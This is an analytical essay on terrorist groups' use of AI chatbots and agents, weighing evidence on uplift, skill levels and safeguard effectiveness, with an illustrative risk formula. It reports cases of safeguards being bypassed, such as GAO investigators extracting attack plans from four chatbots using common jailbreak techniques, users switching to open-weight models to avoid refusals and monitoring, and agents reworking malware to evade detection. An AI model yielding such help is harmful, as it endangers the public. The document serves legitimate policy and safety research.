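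Chatbots are cheap and easy to use, but their answers are not always reliable. Sceptics also point out that few people are online in some countries with serious terrorist threats. In Chad, for example, only about 13 per cent of people used the internet in 2025. Low internet access matters less to a group organised like Boko Haram, where a few people who are online can answer everyone else's questions.

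Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, trace how the Islamic State's supporters adopted AI. The supporters began making propaganda images with it around 2023. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter, and others argued about whether Islam allowed such tools. In June 2025 the magazine of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the phrase. Its practical advice was tame, such as asking a chatbot for business ideas like a modest fashion label.

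Juelich's interviewees said that by then foreign operatives had already visited ISWAP's camps several times to train commanders. Both accounts can be true, because they draw on different people. Broekaert and Clarke mainly studied online posts by supporters and media outlets, much of whose work is propaganda. Juelich spoke to commanders and technical specialists, whose work was fighting. Both accounts cover 2023 and 2024, so the dates don't explain the difference.

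Broekaert and Clarke expect supporters to experiment with a technology first and official outlets to approve it later. ISWAP seems to have learned from visiting operatives instead. If so, a magazine would be a late and incomplete guide to what the organisation was doing. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the small number of documented AI-assisted plots to how little outsiders can see. On one Islamic State chat server, they saw supporters trying chatbots for help with explosives and cyberattacks, but could not tell whether any of it worked.

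More evidence of operational use has since appeared. According to Small Wars Journal, Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered people in territory held by the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, had tried to use Claude to develop missiles. They carried out one failed test of a guided rocket and did not field a working device. Anthropic had access to the accounts, so this evidence does not depend on a former fighter's memory.

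Reactions to Juelich's study since July have mostly concerned how much AI helps the groups that use it. Bacon and Klein, for example, accept that groups use AI but consider the gains incremental. The US government has not settled the matter either. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorism. The covert test that GAO released in November does not address that question, because its investigators posed as attackers and did not study any armed group.

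"Mainly for propaganda" therefore no longer describes groups like ISWAP well, though it may still fit the Islamic State's online supporters. It remains unclear how typical Boko Haram is, because Juelich studied one movement that had foreign trainers, and a group without such contacts may have done very little with AI. Researchers disagree less about the effects so far. Juelich thinks most of the gains are in efficiency, and she, Broekaert and Clarke agree that small efficiency gains can add up to something large.

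### Do beginners or skilled people gain more?

Hughes and colleagues found that beginners on hacking forums got little from chatbots up to the end of 2025, while members who could already program found them useful. Anthropic, however, concluded in September 2026 that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology tasks.

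The findings conflict partly because "gain" can be measured in different ways, and the choice can change whether beginners or experts seem to benefit more from AI. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 1 to 4 per cent and an expert's from 40 to 50 per cent. The beginner's chance quadruples, but the expert's rises by ten percentage points, compared with three for the beginner. If 1,000 beginners and 100 experts try, AI adds 30 successes among the beginners and ten among the experts.

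The task matters too, because a novice can copy the answer to a biology question but has to find the fault when a program crashes. Terrorism researchers make a similar distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Broekaert and Clarke give the example of the Islamic State's vehicle bombs, which became less effective towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's engineers had died. Chatbots mostly supply explicit knowledge, which fits the complaint by former Boko Haram members that they had too few technical experts. The failed rocket test in Yemen also fits, but it is weaker evidence because experts' rockets fail too.

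CSIS expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Attacks often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and a chatbot cannot remove these problems. CSIS's example of a less skilled attacker getting help is the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators allege that he used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. Even if a court accepts this allegation, it will not show how much he learned from each.

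AI agents may help beginners more than chatbots do. Most of the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied had to run and repair a chatbot's code themselves, whereas an agent can run the code and correct its errors. Anthropic describes hackers linked to the Russian state whose agents tested their malware against security products and rebuilt it whenever a product detected it. Those hackers were already skilled, so the example shows that experts gain from agents too.

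The best reason to expect beginners to catch up with experts is that they can now skip some of the preparation. The Chinese group GTG-1002 had to build the software that coordinated its copies of Claude, but Anthropic reports that anyone can now download programs that do much of the same work.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models did some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained people could do. A beginner would still have to give the model the right task, recognise a bad result and, for a weapon, build it.

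The evidence about beginners in 2026 still conflicts. Many on the forums complained that they could not produce anything useful, yet Fadilpašić reported that an unskilled hacker had breached 14 companies with coding agents. Reporters and AI companies tend to publish striking cases, so their accounts probably overstate beginners' success. Forum posts probably understate it, because people who get stuck are more likely to ask for help there. The gap between beginners and experts is probably narrowing fastest for cyberattacks, where an agent can do most of the work, and is likely to narrow more slowly for physical weapons.

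### Do safeguards stop malicious users or only delay them?

From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and soon stopped working. But former Boko Haram members described refusals as manageable, according to HSToday, and GAO's investigators got attack plans from all four chatbots they tested.

Boko Haram's experience is mostly with older safeguards, but GAO's investigators ran their test in spring 2026, so the age of the safeguards can't explain their result. GAO reports that the safeguards reacted each time, but that the investigators got past them with common techniques.

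A better explanation is that these users needed different things. Someone who sells a criminal chatbot needs a jailbreak that works every day, and one that fails after three days could ruin the business. Someone planning a single attack may need only a few answers, and three days could be enough to get them. A safeguard that is quite effective against ordinary cybercrime can therefore be much less effective against terrorism.

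How well a safeguard works also depends on the user's patience. Suppose safeguards delay everyone by two weeks. A person who would lose interest after one week never gets the help, while a group that plans for a year loses only about 4 per cent of its time.

A delay can be valuable even against a group that is willing to wait, if AI's main benefit is speed. GAO thinks the chatbots assembled existing information in hours rather than weeks or months. If so, a two-week delay could cancel much of the advantage. But GAO had no control group, so it could only estimate how long the work would take without them.

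Some users avoid the safeguards altogether by running an open-weight model. Broekaert and Clarke quote someone on the Islamic State's chat server who recommended this because AI companies "may report you to the feds". He seems to have worried about monitoring at least as much as about refusals. Another user said he had generated code with such a model and called it "flawless". But a supporter's boast in a chat room does not show that his group has adopted the model, and Tech Against Terrorism found almost no evidence that terrorist groups used the models it tested.

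Users who move to a private model usually get weaker answers, so safeguards on the leading chatbots can still reduce the help they receive. Broekaert and Clarke doubt that this reduction matters much to terrorists, because weaker models are good enough for many of their purposes.

Anthropic offers some evidence that strong safeguards work. In its September report, the only case involving its more capable Fable or Mythos models was one of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. The other misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 only in June, and the report covers cases up to August, so malicious users had little time to try the new model and the company had little time to catch them.

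Nobody has measured how long current safeguards delay a trained group, or how many people give up because of them. AI companies could begin by counting accounts that made clearly harmful requests, were refused and never asked again. Some of those users will have gone to another company or found what they wanted elsewhere, so the count would be an upper limit on how many gave up.

### How can offenders report gains that a trial did not detect?

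Former Boko Haram members reported more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks, but Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with and without AI in completing the core laboratory tasks.

The people and tasks had little in common. Boko Haram's AI units included bomb-makers and engineers who wanted to improve things the group already did, while the volunteers were novices who worked alone on a series of unfamiliar biological tasks. The volunteer study's main outcome also ignored partial progress, so completing two of the three core tasks counted the same as completing none. An armed group can benefit from many improvements of that size. Differences between the models cannot explain the conflicting findings, because the volunteers had newer models without the usual safety filters.

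Former Boko Haram members also made a different comparison. They compared their group before and after it had chatbots, with no similar group without chatbots to compare it with, whereas Hong and colleagues compared people with and without AI over the same eight weeks. If Hong and colleagues had interviewed only the volunteers with AI, many could truthfully have said that they had learned to grow cells since they started using chatbots, and some would have given the chatbots the credit, even though more than half of the volunteers without AI learned to do it too.

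Some of the reported gains agree with the trial's secondary results. Former members said they no longer had to wait for a trainer to identify captured weapons, and trial participants with AI grew cells about six days sooner on average. Saving that much time can matter to a group even if AI does not change whether it eventually succeeds.

The claim about explosives is still unresolved, because a biology trial with novices can neither confirm nor refute it.

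### Combining the evidence in one estimate

Most studies measure only one or two of the steps between intent and harm. Multiplying the steps together gives a rough estimate of how many additional people succeed because of AI:

extra successes = N × a × g × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of people who intend harm, a is the share of them who use AI for it, and g is the share of those users who get useful answers. The chance of success is p₀ without useful answers and p₁ with them.

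Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people intend harm, 30 per cent of them use AI, and 60 per cent of those users get useful answers. That makes 180 people. If useful answers raise a person's chance of success from 5 to 8 per cent, AI raises the expected number of successes from 50 to 55.4. If 90 per cent use AI, the number rises to 66.2, although neither the models nor the safeguards have changed.

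| Number | Invented value | Best sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who intend harm (N) | 1,000 | Police and intelligence estimates | Many people hide their intent |
| Share who use AI (a) | 30%, then 90% | Interviews, seized devices, forums | Samples miss careful users and people who never tried AI |
| Share of users who get useful answers (g) | 60% | Company account records, red-teaming, benchmarks | Companies see only their own users; testers may ask different questions |
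| Success without useful answers (p₀) | 5% | Records of past plots, control groups in trials | Many failed plots stay secret; a safe task is not an attack |
| Success with useful answers (p₁) | 8% | Uplift studies | Volunteers differ from offenders; models soon become outdated |

The example also shows why cases linked to AI can multiply while AI's effect stays modest. When 30 per cent use AI, about 20 of the 55 successful offenders have used it, including many who would have succeeded anyway. When 90 per cent use it, about 61 of the 66 successful offenders have. Cases linked to AI triple, but total successes rise by only about 20 per cent. The increase in AI-linked plots that Broekaert and Webber found is therefore compatible with the sceptics' view.

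A trial compares everyone who had AI with everyone who did not, so its result already includes people who got useless answers. In the example, AI users as a whole succeed 6.8 per cent of the time (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5), so a trial would measure a gain of 1.8 percentage points rather than 3. Multiplying that gain by 60 per cent in the formula would count the useless answers twice and make the estimate too low.

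By the standard calculation, a trial would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. That is roughly 35 times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. If their 95 per cent interval for the success ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, applied to the 300 AI users in the example, AI could cause from about 11 fewer successes to 24 more. Applying a biology trial's results to other crimes this directly isn't justified, but the calculation shows how uncertain p₁ is even after an expensive experiment.

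The formula also assumes that a useless answer doesn't reduce a user's chance of success. If wrong answers lowered the other 120 users' chance from 5 to 4 per cent, they would prevent 1.2 successes, and the net gain would fall from 5.4 to 4.2 successes. This possibility matters because people in Boko Haram have reportedly died while experimenting with explosives.

AI could also increase N by encouraging people who would otherwise have done nothing. A hundred more people, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would add five successes, almost as many as the technical help adds in the example.

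The calculation also assumes that each person gets help only from their own use of AI, which isn't true in groups that train their members. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to 50 groups of 20, and six members of each group use AI. That is still 30 per cent of people, each with a 60 per cent chance of a useful answer, but they now share what they learn with their group. If the six users' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them gets a useful answer is 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6 per cent. Nearly all 1,000 people then benefit, and extra successes rise from 5.4 to about 30. If all six use the same method and therefore succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 60 per cent and there are 18 extra successes.

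Even these figures are calculated as if each person attacked separately, but members of a group usually attack together. If each of the 50 groups attempts one attack, and useful answers raise a group's chance of success from 5 to 8 per cent, sharing those answers leads to about 1.5 more successful attacks. Each of those attacks could kill many more people than an attack by one person. Trials in which volunteers work alone cannot measure how often groups succeed, but interviewers can ask how many people relied on each account and whether members passed on the answers.
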